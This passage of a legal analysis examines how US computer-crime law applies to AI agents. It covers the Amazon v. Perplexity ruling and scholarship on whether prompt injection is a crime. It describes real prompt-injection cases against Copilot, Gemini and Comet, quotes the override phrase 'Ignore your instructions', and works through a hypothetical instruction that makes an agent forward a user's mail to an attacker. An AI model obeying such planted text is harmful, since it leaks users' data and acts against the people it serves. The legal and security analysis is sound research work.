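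The court first considered Perplexity's own machines. Access under *Van Buren* requires entering a computer, and these machines had not entered Amazon's because they exchanged data only with the customer's computer. In terms of Judge Tung's comparison, the key had never left the customer's computer. The court relied on EFF's brief for this account of the system and, as EFF later reported, said the brief described the product "most clearly".

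Perplexity might still have entered Amazon's computers through the Assistant, much as a burglar could enter a house using a remote-controlled robot. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The court read "whoever" to mean a person and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the Assistant could not legally be the one accessing a computer, however capable it was.

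That does not clear Perplexity, because the court's definition of "whoever" includes companies, and a company can use a tool. The court had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer accessed Amazon, and it decided that the customer did, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the court held that those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. This is the most contestable part of the decision, because a customer may type one sentence and Perplexity's systems then choose every click.

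The court supported its reading with the rule of lenity, which favors the defendant when a criminal statute is unclear. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon illegally, customers who let it in might be criminally liable for helping. The judges doubted that Congress meant to expose shoppers to prosecution for using an AI browser. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), a legal publisher's summary of the opinion, adds that the court saw Amazon's theory as far removed from the statute's purpose of preventing hacking.

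### Getting past Power Ventures and the California statute

Like Perplexity, Power had its users' consent and carried on after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The panel distinguished Power's case because the earlier judges had dealt mainly with authorization and had assumed, without much analysis, that Power accessed Facebook. Power's own systems also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine, as Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

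The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial-court decision about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. The judge found that the extension did not access Meta's servers. Comet's Assistant does more, since it navigates and buys. But Perplexity's servers also had no direct contact with Amazon, which the law firm Ropes & Gray identifies as the decisive fact in *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

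*Power Ventures* still applies to a company that ignores a cease-and-desist letter and connects from its own servers. Courts could therefore treat two agents that look identical to a customer differently because one runs its browser on her laptop and the other in a data center. This distinction is odd, but it fits a statute about entering computers.

The CDAFA claim looked stronger from the statute's wording. California defines access broadly, to include instructing a computer or communicating with it, and Amazon could also argue that Perplexity's instructions caused each request the browser made. The Ninth Circuit answered that the question was still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this was the customer. It held that the two claims "rise and fall together". The California wording about causing access therefore adds less than its text suggests, at least for a supplier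 whose customer chooses the task.

### What the outside groups argued

EFF filed its brief with Mozilla (the maker of the Firefox browser), the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organizations. They argued that toolmakers should not be liable for where people use their tools, and warned that Amazon's theory would let a website forbid password managers or the screen readers that blind people use. They cited Facebook's 2020 threat to invoke anti-hacking laws against the makers of an alternative browser called Friendly. They also cited a 2013 letter in which security experts told Congress that some of them had dropped projects because of legal threats.

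The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute were more concerned with journalists and academics who use automated tools to study large platforms. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that a service acting with a user's consent should be treated as the user. It also argues that if a cease-and-desist letter could make such help a crime, any platform could stop research it disliked by sending one. The brief cites a survey of 167 researchers, which found that fear and other obstacles had diverted, stalled or canceled more than 100 studies of the social network X. Over half of those interviewed mentioned fear of a lawsuit.

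The court adopted the argument that the user is the one who acts. It did not need to decide EFF's other argument, that a public product page stays public even when the visitor is logged in. It also did not decide whether a letter alone can make access unauthorized. Those two points would matter more to most testers, whose disputes with a website are likely to be about permission.

### Amazon's case for control

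Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity controls the Assistant, which cannot work without Perplexity's servers directing it through the store. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address, but autofill does not choose a product and take it to checkout. In a brief supporting Amazon after the decision, the Software & Information Industry Association said the judges had failed to credit evidence of Perplexity's control. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the association complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions.

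Amazon also argued that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and need the power to set terms for them. The agent incidents of summer 2026 make that argument hard to dismiss, because an owner who can't tell an agent from a customer can't watch it more closely or slow it down. The objection is that making a violation a federal crime is a severe way to enforce a rule about labeling software, especially when the owner can write the rule itself and sells a competing product, as Amazon does with its shopping agent, Rufus.

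The court also found little evidence of harm. Amazon said the Assistant might not pick the best product or price, but the court expected dissatisfied shoppers to blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. It found limited evidence of cybersecurity risk and concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

### What remains undecided

The court decided only what "access" means as applied to the Assistant on Amazon.com, on the evidence then before it, and said it was not establishing a legal regime for agents. Different facts, such as a developer with more control over its agent, might lead to a different answer. The law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had proved the $5,000 loss. The court also left tort claims open and, in a footnote, preserved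 Amazon's ability to regulate its users through its terms of service.

The August decision concerned only the temporary order, so Amazon can still win the case with better evidence. On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, arguing that the panel had failed to defer to the trial judge's findings and refused to apply precedent. The court denied the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

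Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court, alleging that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's, contrary to what Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. If Amazon can prove this, the August decision loses its main factual basis. Amazon also still uses technical means to keep agents out, and has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store.

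### What follows for testers

The Ninth Circuit did not consider security tests, so applying its decision to them is inference. The decision most clearly affects the tester in the email example. Her argument that the assistant, rather than she, accessed the hotel's website is now weak in the Ninth Circuit, because a tool can't be the one who accesses a computer. She set the assistant to work and wrote the instruction that named the hotel. If the browser runs on her laptop, she looks very much like the user who accessed the site.

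She then needs authorization of her own. Her valid login helps, and so does the court's reluctance to treat ordinary shoppers as criminals. The court did not decide whether a customer who could lawfully cancel a booking by hand commits a federal crime by having an agent cancel it, though that result would be strange. Its reluctance may not extend to someone who continues after the hotel has told her in writing to stop. The ruling also doesn't help her if the agent opens another guest's booking.

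The hotel could also sue her for breach of contract if its terms forbid agents. In his comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could bring computer-access claims against Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not responsible. The opinion does not answer that question and mentions only private terms of service.

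The decision helps a developer that tests its own agent on live websites less than it helped Perplexity. If the developer's staff write the tasks and the agent's browser runs in the company's data center, the developer's computers contact the website directly, which Perplexity's did not. The developer's employees also direct the agent, so there is no outside customer to count as the user. Moving the browser to an employee's laptop would mean the developer's computers no longer contact the website directly, but there would still be no outside customer. A company acts through its staff, and a court would have little reason to treat an employee doing assigned work as an independent customer.

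The table applies the court's reasoning to four arrangements. Only the first row reflects what the court decided.

| Arrangement | Whose computer contacts the website | Who chooses the task | Who probably accesses the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer shops with Comet | The customer's | The customer | The customer |
| An independent tester runs an agent on her laptop | The tester's | The tester | The tester |
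| An independent tester uses an agent that runs on the developer's servers | The developer's | The tester | The tester, and possibly the developer |
| A developer's staff test an agent on its own servers | The developer's | The developer's staff | The developer |

The third arrangement is the hardest to classify because the tester directs the agent, as Comet's customers do, but the connection comes from the developer, as it did in *Power Ventures*. Ropes & Gray warns that the result may differ for an agent that contacts a third party's servers directly. A developer that invites outsiders to attack its hosted agent could therefore face a claim over websites it didn't choose. The developer would reply that it never intended to access those particular sites.

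The court's reasoning fits poorly when an agent goes to a website that no user directed it to. A court might find that nobody intentionally accessed the site, in which case the claim under 1030(a)(2)(C) would fail. Or it might treat the developer as the one accessing the site, because the developer controls how the agent behaves. In an in-house test, the developer can't argue that a customer accessed the site, so the dispute would be over what its staff intended when they started the run and what they already knew about where the agent might go.

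## Legal analysis of instructions planted for someone else's agent

Perplexity's customers both chose the task and supplied the login. With a planted instruction, one person chooses the task, and another person's agent carries it out with that person's login. Scholars disagree about whether the CFAA applies to the person who wrote the instruction.

The most detailed analysis is by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024). They argue that prosecutors and companies have a reasonable case that prompt injection violates the CFAA, even when a tester acts in good faith, but they find uncertainty at almost every step. They analyze direct injection, where the attacker types the instruction into the model, separately from indirect injection. For each, they distinguish instructions that only retrieve information from those that also do harm.

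### Instructions that only retrieve information

An attacker who gets information out of a model without any permission to use it violates 1030(a)(2)(C) on almost any reading. Most attackers have an account, however, and exceed their access only if they reach an area of the system that is off limits. *Van Buren* gives folders and databases as examples of such areas, which is little help to judges in dividing up a language model.

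Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for two readings. Some passages describe a person entering a forbidden area. On that reading, an attacker who uses the ordinary prompt to persuade the model to reveal its training data has not entered anywhere new. The paper compares him to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into telling him a secret. Another passage describes obtaining information located in off-limits areas. On that second reading, the attacker may exceed his access just by getting information that a filter should have withheld.

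The paper mostly treats the model itself as the computer under attack. When an agent has tools, the computer those tools reach is often more important, and a judge will find it easier to identify the boundaries of a mailbox or a payroll folder than those of a model.

Indirect injection raises a further problem because an innocent user stands between the attacker and the computer. Albert and colleagues reason that if she asks her assistant to summarize a page containing a planted instruction, she accesses the computer without intending to go anywhere she shouldn't, while the attacker has the intent but has not accessed anything. Section 1030(a)(2)(C) requires intentional access, so they think this separation of intent from access limits the attacker's liability.

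### Instructions that cause damage

Courts have generally held that leaking information does not damage a computer, because the data stays intact and available to its owner. An instruction that makes an agent forward a confidential email therefore probably does not violate the damage provisions, but one that makes it delete the email could.

Section 1030(a)(5)(A) looks like the better fit for a planted instruction because it requires a transmission rather than access. In 2023 a federal judge in Georgia described what a person might transmit as "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something". An English sentence aimed at an agent meets that description. But Albert and colleagues point out that the innocent user arguably transmits the sentence, because her software fetches the page, and they see this as a reason to limit liability. The objection seems weaker here than it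 does for access, since the provision covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission", and a person can cause a transmission without being the last one to send it.

The attacker must also have intended the damage, which is hard to show if he did not know which agents would read his text or what they would do with it. Albert and colleagues add that models sometimes behave unexpectedly, so a plaintiff may struggle to prove that the instruction caused the harm.

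The paper overstates the scope of liability under 1030(a)(5)(C). It describes the provision as requiring damage "or" loss, and concludes that the cost of responding to a leak could be enough. The statute requires both, so response costs alone are not enough.

Albert and colleagues suggest a theory under which an attacker could be liable even when an innocent person delivers the malicious input. In their example, an attacker poisons a dataset to get into a model, knowing that a developer will train the model on it. The person who feeds in the data becomes "simply a tool or conduit". They call this theory novel and doubt that a court would necessarily accept it. Because the theory depends on what the attacker knew, it fits at least as well when an attacker emails someone, knowing that the recipient's AI assistant reads his mail.

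### The First Amendment and the Boston subway case

A planted instruction is often a plain English sentence, so a defendant might argue that punishing her for writing it violates the First Amendment. The closest precedent Albert and colleagues cite is a 2008 dispute over a conference talk. Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned to speak at DEFCON, a hacker convention, about flaws in the Boston subway's fare system. They would have shown how to reprogram a ticket to hold up to $655.36, according to The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the subway, sued them under the transmission provision.

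Judge Douglas Woodlock granted a temporary order on August 9, the day before the talk. It barred the students from sharing information that would materially help someone attack the fare system. According to the Digital Media Law Project, he considered the talk a "transmission" and said the students would be aiding and abetting anyone who used it to avoid paying.

The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) then asked for five more months to fix the system. The students argued that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires the same person to both send the information to the protected computer and damage that computer. The MBTA answered in its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion to Convert Temporary Restraining Order* (2008) that the statute covers "chains" of actors. Some malicious email attachments do nothing until an unsuspecting user opens them, and on the students'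 reading, whoever wrote them would escape liability. Planted instructions raise a very similar innocent-user problem. In their reply brief in *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al*, the students maintained that the CFAA "does not regulate pure speech".

A different judge, George O'Toole, refused to extend the order and dissolved it. According to Albert and colleagues, he thought that publishing information to an audience was probably not a "transmission", and that "information" should take its meaning from the technical words around it (program, code and command). The case settled, so he never wrote an opinion. In the remarks that Albert and colleagues quote, he does not answer the MBTA's point about email attachments.

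Albert and colleagues use the case to argue that courts should read the CFAA narrowly when the supposed attack is a sentence such as "Ignore your instructions". They expect that a law punishing such sentences would have to be narrowly tailored, and doubt that the CFAA is. But they acknowledge a line of cases that favors the other side. In one, the Second Circuit denied free speech protection to the signals from a trading program whose sellers told customers to follow them "with no second-guessing". The court reasoned that instructions people follow mechanically do little to serve the values behind that protection. An agent that obeys a hidden sentence also follows it mechanically. The students' audience could disagree and leave, so their case helps a researcher who publishes an example of a planted instruction much more than one who puts it where a stranger's agent will act on it.

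### Why other writers reach different answers

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, is more confident that prompt injection is a crime. Kilovaty (2024) argues in the Lawfare essay *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that a model's restrictions on what it will write are a gate in the *Van Buren* sense, because developers build them in code. Someone who words a prompt to get past them has gone where the developer did not allow. He compares this to SQL injection, which the computer-crime scholar Orin Kerr considers illegal. He also argues that the attacker obtains information even if the model composes its answer on the spot, and that a strange string of symbols at the end of a request can help prove that the attacker meant to get past the restrictions.

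Kerr counts only a "real barrier" as a gate, not a "speed bump", and Kilovaty admits that nobody has a good way to tell which of these a model's restrictions are. In the abstract of the full article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), Kilovaty proposes limiting prosecution to a small set of harmful and dangerous injections.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the opposite view, calling it "a stretch" to describe someone as hacking when they only ask questions that the model will answer. But it adds that using a model's output to hack a different site might violate the CFAA. A planted instruction that sends an agent into somebody's mailbox is more like hacking another site than like coaxing a chatbot to write something forbidden. Someone who doubts Kilovaty's theory could therefore still think that the planted instruction breaks the law.

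Companies have already described direct prompt injection as hacking. Albert and colleagues note that OpenAI told a court in 2024 that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. A year later, the medical-AI company OpenEvidence pleaded prompt injection as a CFAA violation in its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) against its competitor Pathway. It dropped that suit after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that it settled a similar suit a week later, leaving only its case against Doximity. Neither the dropped suit nor the settlement tested whether prompt injection violates the CFAA.

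*Ignore Prior Instructions*, an essay by Cornell undergraduate Thej Khanna in the *Cornell Policy Review*, finds a gap in the law on indirect injection. On a strict reading of *Van Buren*, the attack can succeed without anyone exceeding authorized access, because the attacker only writes in his own web page or email and the agent passes through every access gate with valid credentials. Khanna adds that an agent cannot have the intent that the statute requires, and questions whether ordinary language counts as a "command".

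Kilovaty and Khanna disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they consider different attacks. Kilovaty's attacker types directly into the system he is attacking, so it is clear who accessed it, while Khanna's attacker may never connect to the victim's computer. Both cite Kerr on SQL injection, but the comparison suits Kilovaty's case better, because a SQL attacker also sends his command directly to the website that holds the database. Kilovaty's main disagreement is with *The Mirage*, over whether a content restriction is a gate. Albert and colleagues think *Van Buren* leaves room for either answer.

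They also want different reforms. Khanna wants Congress to expand "exceeds authorized access" to cover an authorized system that someone compels to act outside its user's objectives. His amendment makes no exception for testers, so on its face it would apply to someone who tricked a stranger's agent in order to report the flaw. He would also make companies that deploy agents liable for negligent security. Albert and colleagues want a narrower statute and company safe harbors, which are promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers.

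### Does the innocent user protect the person who planted the instruction?

18 U.S.C. 2(b), the general statute on willfully causing someone else's criminal act, can apply even when the person who carries out the act is innocent. According to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.2 Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(b))*, it is enough that the defendant "puts in motion" an indispensable element of the offense.

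Neither Albert and colleagues nor Khanna discuss section 2(b), so applying it to planted instructions is inference, but it seems to fit well. A tester might plant an instruction that makes a stranger's agent send her his mail. The stranger and his agent may open his mailbox, but the tester may not, and the test under section 2(b) is whether the act would have been a crime if she had performed it herself. This largely closes the gap that Khanna describes, at least for prosecutors. Section 2(b) applies to federal crimes generally, so it also weakens her defense under the Stored Communications Act that the agent, not she, accessed the mail.

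A tester who acted in good faith could still deny that she acted "willfully," which often means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. She could also argue that the only access was the stranger's own and that it was authorized. The Ninth Circuit's reluctance in *Amazon v. Perplexity* to adopt new readings of a criminal statute would help her.

It is less clear whether the stranger could rely on section 2(b) in a civil suit. A court would have to decide whether the CFAA's right to sue covers a violation that exists only because of a separate criminal statute. Plaintiffs do bring civil claims over access by intermediaries. In federal court in Delaware, the airline Ryanair based its CFAA claims on what travel-booking companies "or their agents" had done on its website. But those agents were businesses that presumably knew what they were doing.

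California's CDAFA gives a civil plaintiff a stronger basis for a claim because it expressly covers causing access. Albert and colleagues mention CDAFA only as a similar law and do not consider that language. In Judge Smith's 2026 opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit asked which person caused the access and concluded that it was the customer, who had told the agent to shop. A user whose agent follows a hidden instruction to send his mail to a stranger never asked it to do so, so the person who wrote the instruction is the more plausible cause. This conclusion is also an inference, but it follows from the question the court asked.

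The court's view of an agent as a tool resolves one of Khanna's concerns, because a tool's lack of intent does not matter. A judge has to ask which person was using it. That could be the agent's owner, who started it and supplied the login. He intended no improper access, so under the CFAA the tester would be liable only through section 2(b). Or it could be the tester, for as long as the agent followed her instruction. Smith left open whether a supplier with enough control over its agent might be the one accessing a website. He did not discuss outsiders who take control of an agent, but if a supplier could access a computer through an agent, it would be strange if a hijacker could not.

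The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers some support for the second answer. Under an old principle of that law, delegated authority extends only as far as the purpose for which it was given. A comment in Harvard's JOLT Digest applies this principle to AI agents that start serving their provider instead of their user. If it also applies to outsiders, the agent's permission to handle its owner's mail does not cover sending that mail to the tester. The tester might reply that the Supreme Court refused in *Van Buren* to make authorization depend on purpose, but the police sergeant in that case had his own permission to use the database, and she has none to use the mailbox.

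### Four places to put the same instruction

Suppose the tester always plants the same instruction, which tells an agent to forward the newest message in its user's mailbox to an address she controls. The strength of a claim against her depends mainly on where she plants the instruction. None of the decisions discussed above concerned a planted instruction, so the assessments in the table are inferences. They assume that the agent complies and that nobody gave permission beforehand.

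| Where she puts the instruction | Whose mailbox the agent opens | What she intends | Computer-access claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email to her own inbox | Hers | To test her own agent | Weak |
| Her own public web page | A visitor's | To reach any agent that reads the page | Fairly strong |
| An email to a named person | That person's | To reach that mailbox | Strong |
| A comment on someone else's site | A visitor's, or the site owner's | To reach any agent that reads the comment | Fairly strong for the mailbox's owner, weak for the site unless its own agent complies |

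When a tester uses her own inbox, there is no innocent user, because she both wrote the instruction and set the agent to work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) concludes that a user who orders a crime through an AI agent is liable even if she does not carry out the final act. The tester therefore can't blame the agent, but she doesn't need to, because she is allowed to open her own mail. The developer could still complain that she got past its model's safeguards. That claim depends on Kilovaty's theory, and it has little basis if the developer's rules permit the test. If the agent does something worse that she never intended, her liability becomes complicated, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* says of criminal users whose agents go too far.

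A tester who writes instructions on her own web page does not access anyone else's computer by doing so, because the agents that read the page come to it. A claim arises when one of them complies and sends her a message from a stranger's mailbox. Morris was convicted of intentional access even though he didn't know which computers his program would reach, so saying that she had nobody in particular in mind might not protect her. She would have a better defense if she had put the page up for her own agent, with no links leading to it, and a stranger's agent found it by chance. Her position would also be better if the page only asked visiting agents to end their summaries with a certain word, because she would obtain nothing from anyone's mailbox and it would be hard to say what she had accessed.

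An email to a named person supports the strongest claim against the tester because she chose the mailbox, presumably believing that an agent reads it. The conduit theory requires that kind of knowledge. Sending the email is not in itself unauthorized access, as the union's messages in *Pulte Homes* show. But if the instruction told the agent to delete mail instead of forwarding it, the tester would have sent the harmful text to the victim's mail host herself, and the argument that an innocent user transmitted it would be weak. She might also be charged with attempt if the agent ignored the instruction.

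The recipient's permission would change this analysis only if he gave it in advance. In *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), hackers had broken into Uber's computers and then signed a nondisclosure agreement in which the company purported to authorize what they had done. The Ninth Circuit held that authorization after the fact did not make the earlier access lawful. A tester who plans to surprise someone and then report the flaw may well be thanked rather than sued, but the recipient's later approval would not undo any violation.

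A tester who posts instructions on someone else's site may face claims from the site's owner. If she leaves a comment or a product review through the ordinary form, she uses access that the site gives its users. In the Ninth Circuit, breaking the posting rules is not enough by itself for CFAA liability, so the owner's better claim is for breach of contract. If she alters a page she has no right to edit, she has accessed the site without authorization, and the owner can sue without relying on a legal theory about agents.

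The people whose agents read the comment have much the same claim as visitors to her own page, but she has less control over the test because she cannot see which agents read the comment and may not be able to take it down. The site owner has a stronger claim if it runs its own agent, as a software project might do to sort incoming bug reports. If she files a bug report that tells the agent to send her the project's private files, she is targeting a known owner's agent, and the project's claim would be about as strong as one over an email to a named person.

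## Tests on live products and the limits of permission

Researchers who publish attacks on commercial agents mostly avoid accessing strangers' mailboxes. They send the planted instruction to an account they control, watch what the agent does, and tell the developer before they tell anyone else. This removes the worst legal risk, but the agent still acts on other companies' computers, and the developer can't authorize tests on those.

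### Four tests of products in use

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. A single incoming email could make Copilot send out information from those files without the recipient clicking on anything. Aim had reported the flaw months earlier, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before Aim published. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Copilot, the mail and the documents all ran on Microsoft's systems, so Microsoft could give permission for nearly everything such a test would touch, which is true of few agent tests.

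Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed in August 2025 that a Google Calendar invitation could carry instructions to Gemini, Google's assistant. When the account's owner asked about the week ahead, Gemini read the invitation and acted on it. In the demonstrations, Gemini deleted appointments, operated the lights and shutters in an apartment, and started a video call. The researchers attacked their own accounts and had told Google in February, which gave the company time to add defenses. However, the video call ran on Zoom, and Google can't authorize tests of another company's product.

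Brave, a browser maker, reported a similar flaw in Perplexity's rival browser Comet that same month. Its researchers put an instruction in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarize the page. The agent found the email address on the user's Perplexity account, fetched a login code from the user's Gmail, and posted both on Reddit. Brave told Perplexity about the flaw on July 25 and published its findings on August 20, believing Perplexity had fixed it. Brave later added that the fix was incomplete.

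Brave's test of Comet also involved Google and Reddit, which had nothing to do with the product. The mailbox appears to have belonged to the demonstrators, who could permit access to it, so Google would have had little reason to object. The Reddit comment was riskier, because anyone else's agent that opened the page might have read it too.

The fourth test concerned connectors, the software that links an assistant to a mailbox or a database. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the standard. In controlled experiments they got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services, and they identified ways flaws in AI tools could expose private networks.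 They did not report entering Anthropic's own systems. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security made public, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed.

Testing a connector is legally safer than testing a live service, because the tester can often install the connector on her own machine and use invented data. Still, one of the researchers, Yuval Elbar, told Matthews that what they had done had scared him, "But I'm the good guy." As *Morris* shows, good intentions are no defense to a charge of unauthorized access, though nothing in the published account suggests that Elbar needs a defense.

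No lawsuit over any of these four tests has become public, but that is only weak evidence that they were legal. A company that receives a free report of a serious flaw has little to gain from suing the sender, whether or not the test was legal. Reddit had no particular reason to notice one odd comment, and website owners can't sue over visits they never noticed. Anyone with a CFAA claim over a test in July 2025 also still has time to sue, normally until July 2027, and a claimant under California's statute would have a year longer.

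The public record is also selective, because researchers who abandon a project after a threatening letter have no results to publish. The four cases suggest that developers tolerate, and often act on, careful tests that researchers run on their own accounts, but they provide very little evidence of how a hotel or a mail host would react.

### What Anthropic allows testers to do

Many companies publish rules for outside testers, and some pay them for finding flaws (a bug bounty). The rules often include a safe harbor for testers who follow them. In its bounty rules of May 7, 2026, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action against anyone who makes a good-faith effort to comply. Anthropic alone decides whether someone has done so ("in our sole determination").

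Anthropic's rules prohibit testers from downloading or keeping any data, intentionally reading other people's communications, or touching accounts that aren't their own. Testers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove that it exists. They also have to label their requests with their username on HackerOne, the company that hosts the program, so that Anthropic can recognize them as researchers. If the agent visits another company's website during the test, such as a hotel's, its requests to that site don't carry the label.

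This program doesn't clearly cover or exclude indirect prompt injection. It accepts reports of flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code but excludes problems with what its models write, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), which testers can email to a different address. An injection exploits how a model reads text, but the result may be a leaked email, which looks like an ordinary security breach. A tester who misjudges whether the program covers her work could lose the safe harbor, so it makes sense to ask Anthropic first.

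Anthropic's rules on third parties are in a separate document, the *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It covers systems "owned, operated, or controlled by us" and excludes those "owned, operated, or controlled by any third party, including any service provider", even if they have an Anthropic web address. An earlier program on HackerOne, which Anthropic (2026) closed in May, had the same exclusion and directed testers to follow the third party's disclosure rules. The May bounty rules contain no such clause. They refer to "Anthropic's systems", which are identified in a separate list.

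These definitions are hard to apply to rented software. Suppose Anthropic keeps its sales records in a program that another company hosts. Anthropic controls its own account and decides which employees can log in, but the supplier owns the servers and operates the program, so the system fits the definitions of both covered and excluded systems. The exclusion probably takes precedence because it specifically mentions service providers. A tester who assumes otherwise is relying on the goodwill of both Anthropic and the supplier.

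Anthropic also requires testers to obey all applicable laws during their research. If the agent in the email example accessed another guest's hotel booking without authorization, the hotel could sue the tester, and Anthropic could decide that she had broken its rules and lost her protection.

### Why a safe harbor covers only one company

A claim for unauthorized access belongs to the person or company harmed. A developer can waive only its own claims against a tester, so the hotel could still sue a tester who followed all of the developer's rules.

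People who draft safe harbors usually point out that a company cannot give permission on behalf of third parties. Disclose.io, which publishes model policies for companies to copy, limits its *Safe Harbor* to legal claims that the adopting company controls and adds that the policy "does not bind independent third parties". GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary, warns researchers that it cannot authorize out-of-scope testing on behalf of third parties.

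The same limit applies to the safe harbor for AI research that HackerOne (2026) launched in January to supplement an older one for conventional software. The new one covers attempts to probe a model's behavior or get around its safety measures, which ordinary bounty programs often leave out. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to waive terms of service that would restrict it, and to support researchers who face claims from third parties. But it "applies only to AI systems owned or controlled by the adopting organization". Adopting it does not bring any more systems into scope for testing, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies and researchers.

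HackerOne and disclose.io recommend that companies declare research authorized. This gives testers the owner's permission, which removes part of the CFAA offense, so a prosecutor would have difficulty bringing a charge over that company's computers. Anthropic's safe harbor promises only that Anthropic will not take legal action. A tester could reasonably argue that a company authorizes testing by inviting it, but explicit written authorization would protect her better.

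After *Sullivan*, a researcher needs permission before she starts. HackerOne recommends that a safe harbor protect good-faith research even before the researcher submits a report and accepts the terms. It also thinks a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, but Anthropic reserves that decision for itself.

Companies offer testers only modest support against third parties. Under disclose.io's model clause, if a third party takes legal action, the company will "take steps to make it known" that the tester complied with its policy. A letter saying so might help the tester show that she meant no harm, but it wouldn't show that the third party had agreed to anything. A promise to cover her legal costs would be worth much more, but the clause doesn't include one.

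GitHub offers more useful protection when a researcher's report affects another company. It may pass on technical details to that company, but only after the company has committed not to take legal action against the researcher. This commitment comes from the party that might sue, but it is made after the test and doesn't help if the company has already found the researcher's activity in its own logs.

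### Proposals for broader protection

In computer security, a red team traditionally has permission to attack. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for outsiders who test released AI systems and may not have anyone's explicit consent. It asks AI companies to commit to a legal safe harbor for good-faith research and a technical safe harbor that would keep the companies from suspending researchers' accounts.

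Their case rests partly on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, so it doesn't measure how often companies threaten anyone. They observe that researchers who are unsure how a company will react have a reason to choose milder subjects. These researchers may also test what a model writes instead of what it does with tools. If that is right, legal uncertainty discourages the tests that would reveal the most about agents.

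The two commitments would work well for chatbots, where the developer is the party most likely to object. They would do less for agents, because Longpre and colleagues were writing about developers' own terms of service and enforcement, and an agent's mail host has separate terms. Google suspended the account behind Irarrázaval's email assistant because of the volume of incoming mail, and a promise from the underlying model's developer would not have prevented the suspension.

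Stanford HAI's 2025 policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged their work.

Legislators could go further than developers, because a statute can limit the hotel's right to sue. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call on both policymakers and developers to create safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing. They would protect only auditors who follow established best practices, and they want to avoid a "liability gap". In agent tests, such a gap would most obviously arise if a careless tester wiped out a hotel's bookings and the hotel could not recover the loss from anyone. A statute could prevent this by protecting testers from prosecution while leaving them liable for the damage they cause. That would be a fairly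 small change, since federal prosecutors are already instructed not to charge good-faith researchers.

### The Justice Department's policy and third parties

Those instructions are the Justice Department's charging policy of May 2022. Longpre and colleagues quote its definition of good-faith research, which requires the researcher to access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and to do so "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".

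Those individuals include the people whose messages an agent opens. A tester who fills a mailbox with invented messages has designed her test to avoid harming them. The tester in the email example instead connected a mailbox she had used for years and told the agent to forward a client's latest message to an outside address. If she owned that address, she could say that nobody else saw the message, which is a fair but incomplete answer. It would be a poor answer if the address belonged to someone else.

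The condition is about how the researcher designs the test, so one unexpected action by an agent should not automatically disqualify her. The condition will be harder to meet if she leaves the agent on the open internet with no way to stop it, particularly now that agents are known to have contacted real people during exercises.

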